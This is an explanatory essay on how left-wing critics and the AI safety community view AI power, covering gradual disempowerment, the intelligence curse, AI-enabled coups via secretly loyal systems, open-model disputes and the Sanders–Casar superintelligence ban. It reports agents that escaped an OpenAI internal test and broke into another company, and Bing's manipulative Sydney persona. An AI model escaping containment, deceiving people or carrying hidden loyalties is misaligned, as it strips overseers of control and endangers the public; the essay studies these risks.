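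The optimisation comparison explains much of the safety community's impatience. An engineer who learns that her model will serve capital still doesn't know which part of the training to change. But some left critics make practical requests. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, which is an engineering instruction, though an unwelcome one. Others want the public to have the power to refuse a system, and Marxists want to change who owns it. An engineer can't make either change on her own, so she could easily conclude that the critics had proposed nothing.

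Häggström wants ethicists and safety researchers to unite against the accelerationists, who think that too much caution is the real danger. He once found it absurd to class safety researchers with accelerationists, as Torres does. After reading Torres, he now accepts part of Torres's sociological argument, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all endorse safety but still race ahead with AI development.

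### "The left is missing out on AI"

In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans extended the complaint from ethicists to the left as a whole. In Transformer, a newsletter about AI, he argues that left-wing intellectuals have come to agree that a language model only predicts the next word, and so treat every question about what AI can do as closed. He quotes a sentence to this effect from each of The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, along with a social media post with more than 70,000 likes and the novelist Cory Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete". He traces the idea to Emily Bender.

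Kagan-Kans argues that people who believe AI is autocomplete need a second belief to explain the trillions of dollars invested in it. Usually, they believe it is a con. He finds the resulting view of jobs incoherent, because it holds that bosses are replacing workers with something that can't do the work. But the view is coherent, since an employer can replace people with a tool that does their job badly, and some have.

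His comparison with climate denial is more telling. Carbon dioxide absorbs enough heat to warm the planet, though someone who knew only that it makes up 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere might think it too scarce to matter. "It just predicts the next token" has the same fault, because it describes a mechanism correctly but uses "just" to dismiss its effects without measuring them. The comparison fails in another respect, because people who deny climate change reject a broad scientific consensus built on decades of measurements, and no such consensus exists on how far or how fast AI will advance. A sceptic about superintelligence in 2050 is disputing a forecast. But n+1 made its own forecast in autumn 2025, that AI's progress was already slowing and would stall, and the models released since then have refuted it.

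Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge and has long tried to discuss advanced AI in left-leaning circles, told Kagan-Kans that people there regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. He understands the suspicion, since company heads say their technology might destroy the world but build it anyway, which leads newcomers to conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. He also says that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave for companies, which have the computing power, while universities kept more of the doubters. People who trust professors and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from doubters. Kagan-Kans accepts that this sorting has probably also made the companies too optimistic.

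Others had made the same complaint from different political positions. Garrison Lovely made a socialist case against the AI companies in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, and wrote there that the left by and large "isn't seriously engaging with AI". The conservative columnist Ross Douthat wrote in *The left need sharper AI politics* that progressives were dismissive of AI and were losing touch with how fast it was moving.

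### Which left?

Kagan-Kans blames academia for these views, but most of the people he quotes are not scholars of AI. They include a podcast host, a novelist, a former professor who now writes for The Atlantic, and whoever wrote the popular post. Bender is the main exception, and she is a linguist whose work belongs at least as much to AI ethics as to the left. He includes no Marxist scholars of AI, although Marxist work such as *Inhuman Power*, which describes machines that work for wages, clearly does not treat the technology as trivial.

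A historian who commented on the Transformer article thought Kagan-Kans had picked the wrong academics. Humanities scholars, the historian wrote, worry less about whether chatbots work than about how they affect students, who get them before learning to do the work themselves. The article is therefore a fair account of some magazines and much of social media, but not of left scholarship. Still, far more people read The Nation than journals of Marxist theory, so the magazines may matter more to a political movement.

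Gita Jackson's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, published in Aftermath, is one of the angriest replies to Kagan-Kans. It argues that leftists love high-speed trains and mRNA vaccines, and judge a technology by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods. That is a serious answer to the charge of hating technology. But Jackson partly proves Kagan-Kans's point by insisting that predicting the next token remains "exactly as simple as it sounds" however often a machine does it, and by offering as evidence that chatbots miscount the letter R in "strawberry". Jackson does correct Kagan-Kans about Aaron Bastani, whom Kagan-Kans praises for imagining an automated communism but who does not seem enthusiastic about generative AI.

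Brian Merchant disagreed with those who call the left ignorant about AI. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026), he pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, popular state laws, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them. He argued that much of this draws on left-liberal criticism, although he gave the heads of AI companies some credit for frightening people. He suspected that those who call the left ignorant want to change the subject of the debate.

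Merchant's polls measure public opinion, while Kagan-Kans was assessing whether the left understands AI. A movement can win over the public while misjudging the technology, so the polls are not evidence about whether AI is autocomplete. Merchant himself doesn't fit the caricature of a left critic who thinks AI is useless. In a conversation for the Carnegie Endowment in July, he said he would "definitely not" call it that, and agreed that it can write decent code. He is less exact about extinction. In September he described the fear as one of AI becoming "sentient or semi-sentient", which the safety community's argument doesn't require.

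Later events gave his claim about public opinion some support. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, reports that voters went against data centres on 40 of the 41 measures about them in the November midterms. The results show that this opposition is popular, but they are weaker evidence that the left is leading it, since people of any politics can resent a higher electricity bill.

By then Merchant had also changed his account of who was winning. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026), published in September, complained that the story of an all-powerful AI was displacing even Donald Trump's boasts about American dominance and left Anthropic and OpenAI well placed to profit. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom Kagan-Kans quotes, had warned that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for discussing it. Merchant seems to believe that this has happened and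 that the wrong people set the rules.

Catherine Bracy's contribution to the exchange is the most useful because she criticises her own side. She heads TechEquity, a Californian group that leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations. In *The Critics are Right*, she calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly agrees with the left's critics. She writes that anyone who works on AI policy on the left has to admit that many colleagues think the technology is overblown. She thinks it hardly matters politically whether they are right, because AI is already changing society and a movement can't offer a vision of something it has declared unimportant. She attributes much of the left's recent success to the industry's bad behaviour.

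Bracy also says that AI safety groups have more money than hers and "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". Häggström, however, reports that the hostility comes mostly from the other side. They may both be right, since he was counting calls for silence, mainly from academics, and she was describing how campaign groups treat each other. Both rely only on personal experience and selected examples.

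Bracy's sharpest criticism is of the part of the left that does take AI seriously. She thinks its work "lacks soul" because it answers people's fears for their children, their relationships and their sense of purpose with phrases such as "surveillance capitalism". She considers the analysis of corporate power essential to winning, but wants campaigners to connect it to what people are afraid of losing.

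## Do both sides fear the same concentration of power?

Bracy wants campaigners to connect corporate power with what people are afraid of losing. Writers on both sides have named the same loss, people's ability to withhold their cooperation. Owners have needed workers, and rulers have needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so these people could demand something in return. If machines do the work instead, whoever controls the machines no longer needs their cooperation. Three works from the safety community set out this danger in early 2025. Critics of the technology industry had approached it by starting with the power that a few companies already hold.

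### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever rebelled. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. They suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

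In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn money because their work is useful, and companies compete to make what those people want. AI that worked better and more cheaply would break this circle, because people would have less work to sell and less money to spend. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the replacement of human workers.

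States depend on people in a similar way. Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. "Rentier" states, which live off oil or another resource instead of taxing their citizens, have less need to listen to them. The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them, but it could survive if AI systems wrote, spread and read most published material. Kulveit and colleagues have only a small example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

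Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the worse one, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Payments funded by a tax on AI would help prevent the worse outcome but could bring about the milder one, because citizens would depend on the government for income instead of the government depending on them for taxes. They also suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

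Many left scholars would reject the premise that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with human interests. Kulveit and colleagues, who don't claim that the institutions are just, need only the weaker claim that being useful has protected people from something worse. Colonial history partly supports this. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers who wanted indigenous people's land more than their labour set out to eliminate them as peoples. But slaveholders needed the people they enslaved and still denied them freedom, so being needed helps people mainly when they can also withhold their work.

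*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is weak because chips and data centres depend on working power grids, supply chains and courts. It is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, who expects those systems to wear down until a shock destroys them, than for Kulveit and colleagues, in whose scenario the economy might boom while people lose their say in it.

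### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, begin with office jobs, where they expect companies to stop hiring juniors and then remove staff layer by layer, until some boards replace even the chief executive with software. Useful work is most people's main source of power, so they would lose power as well as wages. States and companies would have little reason to educate them or keep them content, just as rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect their population.

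The record of oil states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that ruling elites set welfare policy according to the threats they see to their rule. This makes Oman a less reassuring precedent, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear from an angry population.

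Norway is a harder case for the theory. It invested its oil income in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway, unlike most states, already had a stable democracy and capable officials when it found oil. But they also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that relatively democratic states avoided the political damage oil usually did. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about weak democracies than about strong ones. However, oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so Norway still needs its taxpayers, and no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work.

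### Coups without soldiers

Someone who needed nobody's obedience could also take power suddenly. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state:

- Open loyalty: a political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
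- Secret loyalty: someone at an AI company builds a hidden allegiance into systems that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup.
- Exclusive access: a few insiders keep the strongest systems to themselves and gain superhuman abilities in cyberattack, weapons design, strategy and persuasion.

The failure of an earlier coup shows how much plotters have needed other people. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. The regular army would not fire on them, but some 12 million workers went on strike, senior civil servants would not cooperate, and the central bank refused to give Kapp money. He gave up after four days. If machines that obeyed him had done the civil service's work, they would have paid out the money and kept the trains running.

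Aligning AI in the narrow sense of making it do what its owner wants would help a future coup leader like Kapp. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. AI systems would then refuse some of the orders that people refuse now, and whoever wrote the systems' rules would decide which orders those were.

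A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* connected this danger to the older fear of rogue AI. The commenter argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other humans to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

### The strike

The workers who stopped Kapp were acting on an old socialist idea that people who own nothing still have power, because nobody can run a mine or a railway without them. In 1863 the poet Georg Herwegh wrote in a song for Germany's first workers' party that all the wheels stand still if the worker's strong arm wills it. W. E. B. Du Bois extended the idea to slavery in 1935. He wrote that during the American Civil War perhaps half a million enslaved people took part in a "general strike" by leaving the plantations, which deprived the Confederacy of their labour.

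In *Capital*, Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes" and cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer. After the engineers' strikes of 1851, Nasmyth brought in self-acting machine tools, cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750 and reported a considerable rise in profits. The dismissed men also weakened the position of those who stayed, since any employer could threaten to hire them instead. Drago and Laine's argument is essentially the same story extended to every occupation, leaving dismissed workers no other trade to go to. Marx did not think capitalism could reach that point, because he believed that profit came from human labour.

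Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who has sued AI companies for using other people's work as training data, updates the socialist account in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He draws on Marx to explain a danger to liberal democracy. Nineteenth-century workers and industrialists fought, sometimes violently, but they needed each other. Workers had leverage over employers through their labour and over governments through their votes. Butterick expects AI companies to take people's jobs and then supply them with basic goods, as employers did in company towns. "How do you bite the hand that feeds?" he asks. The American government can't stop someone's unemployment benefit for criticising it, but a private company could cut off its critics.

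Butterick expects AI's owners to keep redundant people dependent, while Drago and Laine expect owners to neglect them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggest that either could happen. Under either outcome, people couldn't put pressure on the owners by refusing to work.

Workers still have some leverage now. Drago and Laine expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, so the electricians and builders who put up data centres should keep their leverage for longer than programmers. Unions that wait until automation is complete to bargain over it will have no leverage left.

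### The power that companies already hold

Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) is about how universities already depend on a few large companies to study modern AI. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute with Kate Crawford in 2017 and helped organise staff protests at Google the following year. She argues that the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that these companies control, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Universities' dependence gives the companies influence over what the public learns about their products. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the American military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. She warns that criticism of AI may never reach the people who most need it.

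Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, a report for AI Now, apply a similar analysis to the whole economy. They observe that new companies seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023, but two years later the leading challengers relied on large established companies, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. By then, banks, employers and courts had spent more than a decade using automated systems to judge people who often could not see how the systems worked or contest the result. Brennan and colleagues think these systems strengthen whoever deploys them, "whether or not the technology even works well".

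That last point separates them from the safety writers, whose arguments all depend on AI that can do people's jobs. A program that wrongly rejects a benefit claim needs no great ability, because its power over the claimant comes from an agency treating its answer as final. The loss is still similar to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the claimant can no longer appeal to a clerk who might bend a rule.

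In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let its contract lapse, but it did not stop the project, which continued with other suppliers. Palantir now provides the Maven tool that Marcetic wrote about. Google's engineers had leverage because they were hard to replace. Drago and Laine give the same reason for Silicon Valley's high salaries and free laundry, but add in a note that engineers may no longer be hard to replace now that AI is so much better at programming.

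### Where the two accounts differ

| Argument | Who gains power | When | How capable AI must be | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate capture | A few technology companies | Already happening | Existing systems, even faulty ones | Antitrust; resisting the industry's drive for ever larger systems |
| Dependence on AI companies for goods | The same companies, at the government's expense | Beginning now | Able to replace many workers | Taxation, which the companies would resist |
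| Intelligence curse | Companies and states that control AI | Possibly within years | Better and cheaper than people at most work | AI that assists people; stronger democracy |
| AI-enabled coups | One leader or a small group | When AI broadly surpasses people | Able to replace soldiers, officials and strategists | Rules, audits and shared access |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps no human at all | By stages | Better than people in most roles, without any sudden jump | Human oversight; limits on AI; international agreement |

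The disagreement over who gains power matters most for theory. Left critics usually look for the people who profit from an arrangement, but Kulveit and colleagues think there might eventually be no such people. They mention that English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth. Today's shareholders could also start out owning a great deal and lose control of it. Marxists should find this easier to accept than most people, because Marx treated capitalists as agents of a process that none of them controls.

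The remedies can work against each other. Breaking up a monopoly weakens its owner, but the new firms might hand decisions to AI faster to beat each other, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues fear. Merging the leading laboratories into one public project would end that race, but it would also give a head of government the single obedient system that a coup requires. Strong unions can restrain companies only while the companies need workers. A pause in AI development would delay the harms that require better AI, but it wouldn't help someone whom a faulty program has already refused a loan.

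Antitrust has also achieved less than AI Now hoped. After a court ruled Google's search monopoly illegal, the American government asked it to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Brennan and colleagues welcomed the request in June 2025, and took OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome as a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach users without the largest tech companies. That September the judge refused to order the sale, partly because he thought AI chatbots were becoming serious competitors to Google. Two months later Meta won the monopoly case against it.

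### Open models: misuse or monopoly?

The two fears conflict most directly over open models. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses them. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately and retrain it. This frees users from the developer's prices and politics, but it also lets them remove safeguards against, for example, helping to make a biological weapon, and nobody can recall the copies.

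Two letters brought the dispute to Washington in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations called for wider use of open models, and within ten days more than 270 had signed. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI work and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the letters point towards the same future. In Scott's view, the first would embed AI throughout the economy and public life, and the second could make the companies that build the strongest models indispensable to writing the rules for them.

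Scott's suspicion of the first letter is reasonable, because NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that openness alone does not break up the industry, because anyone who wants to build or run a large model still needs computing power, data and labour that few can afford. The need for computing power also limits what open models can do against a coup. Publishing the weights would not make a citizens' group with ten processors equal to plotters with a million.

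Even so, open models have value for people who distrust the companies. A university can study one without permission, which partly answers Whittaker's worry about dependence, and a hospital can keep using one after its developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. These benefits are large for a model of modest ability, but they might not outweigh the risk from a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, since one user could then harm millions. Whether a model should be open therefore depends on what it can do, and a fixed rule for or against open models would be a mistake.

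Both sides can argue that the outcome they fear is irreversible. Safety researchers point out that a court can break up a monopoly but cannot retrieve published weights. But if the works on coups and disempowerment are right, a monopoly on sufficiently powerful AI might also be irreversible, because its owner could overrule or ignore the court.

Some safety writers have tried to avoid both dangers. Drago and Laine want to harden the world against AI catastrophes first, for instance by improving defences against engineered diseases, because fear of such attacks strengthens the case for central control of AI. They then want to spread AI widely. This order is sensible, but it relies on defences improving at least as fast as the models. Drago discusses the tension between centralised safety and democratisation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse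 (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would instead give several institutions access to the strongest systems without publishing the weights. A parliament or court could then use the same AI as the government it checks. Keeping the weights private limits misuse but leaves those institutions dependent on the developer, so the law would have to stop a company or president from cutting off their access.

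### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) says that fears of existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anything else. Many critics add that rules based on those fears would keep out competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave them grounds for suspicion in May 2023 when he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models.

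The economic basis for the charge is that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on a smaller company. If safety tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half at one with revenue of $40 million. The left has made this argument about other industries. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that America's largest meatpackers had welcomed federal inspection in 1906 because it reassured foreign buyers and imposed the same standards on smaller rivals. But people who ate the meat had good reason to want inspection too, so a rule can help the leading companies and still protect the public.

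The usual reply is that a well-designed rule exempts small companies. The Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would not have covered small companies, and for a new rival that could afford such a model, $20 million of tests would add at most a fifth to the cost. The main obstacle would be getting the computing power. Whittaker's essay shows that this power was concentrated in a few companies well before any government wrote rules on catastrophic risk.

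The leading companies' behaviour also counts against the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill, which is odd if such rules mainly serve to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that AI companies have an incentive to resist regulation that threatens their future profits. Altman's request to the Senate fits both theories, since a company can favour regulation in general but oppose a bill that would bind it.

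The charge is stronger for open models. If the law makes developers guarantee that their safeguards stay in place, nobody can lawfully publish the weights of a covered model, because users can retrain it to remove them. Companies that sell access to closed models would then lose some of their cheapest competitors. That may be justified for the most dangerous models, but lawmakers who accept it should also limit what the remaining companies can charge and whom they can refuse to serve.

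Scott raises a different problem, which exemptions for small firms do not solve. Regulators who lack their own experts and computers will have to ask the leading companies which dangers to test for and what counts as passing. The companies could then shape the rules even if they had opposed the law. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for public laboratories that run their own tests, and by giving university critics the same access to the models. Whittaker wants research that doesn't depend on the companies, and safety researchers need it just as much to check the companies' safety claims.

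## Have the two sides joined forces in politics?

Politicians, union leaders and campaigners on the American left now work openly with the AI safety community, but left critical scholars mostly do not. Two leading left-wing members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar, have proposed a bill to create a public agency that would examine AI companies' systems itself and enforce a ban on superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill.

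### How Sanders came to AI risk

Sanders started with jobs, warning in an October 2025 report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million of them in the United States. His office's announcement, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, lists remedies he had mostly favoured for years, such as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and seats for workers on company boards, along with a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. In a later Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, but he mentioned the economy, war, the environment and children's education first. Transformer reported that he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley in February 2026. He then announced three bills.

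| Date in 2026 | Bill | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | AI Data Center Moratorium Act, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | No new or upgraded AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect workers, civil rights and humanity's future |
| 18 June | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until federal rules exist |

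Sanders added the safety community's concern to his programme and kept his existing concerns. His office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented the halt to data centre construction as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". By September he was siding with the "doomers", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), while others still regarded the doomers' fears as hype for the industry.

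The June and September bills conflict. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the public's expected holding at $7 trillion. If a pause cut share prices by a fifth, the fund would lose $1.4 trillion. A government that paid for social programmes out of the fund would have a strong reason to let development continue. Some left-wing supporters of a pause therefore want the public to control the technology before it takes a share of the profits.

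### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold for superintelligence than safety researchers usually do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

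The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would make a system illegal if it had even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, also lists the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. He points out that, according to the sponsors' press release, today's models can automate research, so by their account the bill would outlaw the best systems already in use.

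That is a fair reading of the text. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI can still be true, because a program that only reads X-rays has none of these traits. But a chatbot that once lied to a tester might have one, and someone would have to decide how much deception counts. This matters because the penalties go up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen notes that they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

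The bill to ban artificial superintelligence would also make developers of other advanced systems wait for a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. They would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before release. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office says this would hold Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to their earlier commitments to halt or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The announcement also says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its escaped agents had done in July.

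The Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December. Not every safety group wanted the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

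By November Casar himself was talking about a "skinny bill" that he thought might win some Republican support. It would target recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. This would keep the part that matters most to the safety community, but presumably leave for later the new department, the part that would give the public lasting power over the industry.

### From a statement to an assembly

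People on the left and right had already signed the same statement. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, signed it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prominent signatories from left of centre included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Both come from mainstream liberal politics rather than the socialist left.

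In March 2026, labour unions and progressive groups joined Bannon and a number of faith groups in announcing the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that two of the declaration's five themes were avoiding concentration of power and holding companies accountable. The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the declaration, had changed its approach considerably since 2015, when its research priorities treated AI's economic harms as side effects to be managed.

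The institute then organised the Pro-Human Assembly, which met in Washington on 15 September. Bannon spoke straight after Sanders. Casar and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also spoke, as did the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy. According to Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was also due to take part. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan reported in *Hit the brakes* (2026).

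Sanders and Bannon agreed about the power of technology companies but disagreed about China. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi describes Sanders asking Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating anything at home. These plans are hard to combine, because a treaty that both governments trusted would probably need inspectors in each other's data centres, and a quarantine would keep Chinese inspectors out of American ones.

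A coalition like this can block a law more easily than it can pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Bannon and progressive groups had both campaigned against the ban and Blackburn had turned against it. They could all reject the ban for different reasons, but they would have to agree on the text of a law to prohibit superintelligence.

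The unions also had their own interests, including the jobs of building trades members who earn their living constructing data centres. In April, Shuler stood beside Sanders and called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", as Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported. Two months later, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), union leaders at the AFL-CIO's convention made clear that they did not support Sanders' moratorium on data centres.

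### The companies' warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

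This puts the companies in an awkward position whether or not the warnings are hype. Their lawyers can either stand by the warnings and concede that the product is dangerous, or call them exaggerated and confirm what Richard Seymour and other critics have been saying about the sales pitch.

The awkwardness may not be enough to win the case. Many lawful products are dangerous, and a seller who warns about a danger is usually in a better position than one who hides it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have also had to show that the practice they challenge caused them to lose money or property. A future extinction would not count, so the nonprofits would need to find a loss that has already occurred.

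### The case for an alliance

In July 2025 Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist who later became mayor of New York, hired Maya Handa to manage his general election campaign (Stark-Miller, 2025, *Mamdani shakes up campaign staff in pivot from primary to general election*). Handa now advises Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for AI regulation, and has tried to persuade LessWrong's readers that the populist left already knows how to fight their battle. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), posted under the name themayadecline, Handa argues that any rule that meaningfully lowered the risk of extinction would also reduce the AI companies' profits, and that safety campaigners should therefore not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be on their side when Congress considers serious limits, however responsible Anthropic sounds.

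Handa extends this to laws against other harms, such as the use of AI to deny people health benefits or replace workers without compensation. Those laws would reduce profits too, and Handa thinks the harms they address make society less able to withstand a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh reached a similar view through philosophical argument.

But two laws with the same opponent can have different effects. Keeping chatbots out of schools would cost OpenAI some sales, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. Handa's argument also works better against companies than against their employees, because staff and shareholders often want different things. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, said that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

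The matching appeal to left-wing organisers, which has also circulated on LessWrong, starts from the break-in of July 2026 and doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. According to the appeal, the left has learned to fight over the resources AI consumes, such as electricity and land, and over where companies use it, such as in therapy, but has done little about what the systems can do. The agents that broke into another company were part of an internal test, so a law about released products would not have stopped them. On this view, OpenAI was negligent because it did not use the monitoring methods that safety researchers had already developed.

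This appeal includes a good reply to the suspicion that the warnings are hype. If the warnings are a sales pitch, a legal pause would defeat it by preventing sales. Skeptics can therefore support a pause to call the companies' bluff, alongside people who believe the warnings.

Alex McCoy, who leads left coalition-building at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety community would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with other constituencies. McCoy regards lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of an underlying problem, a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. The safety community's own protests have been small, and one outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI.

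McCoy was too pessimistic about money. Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million on the November midterms, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). In October, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups had threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The two main populist groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The groups may have picked candidates who were going to lose anyway, but politicians are likely to notice the record.

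### Objections on the left

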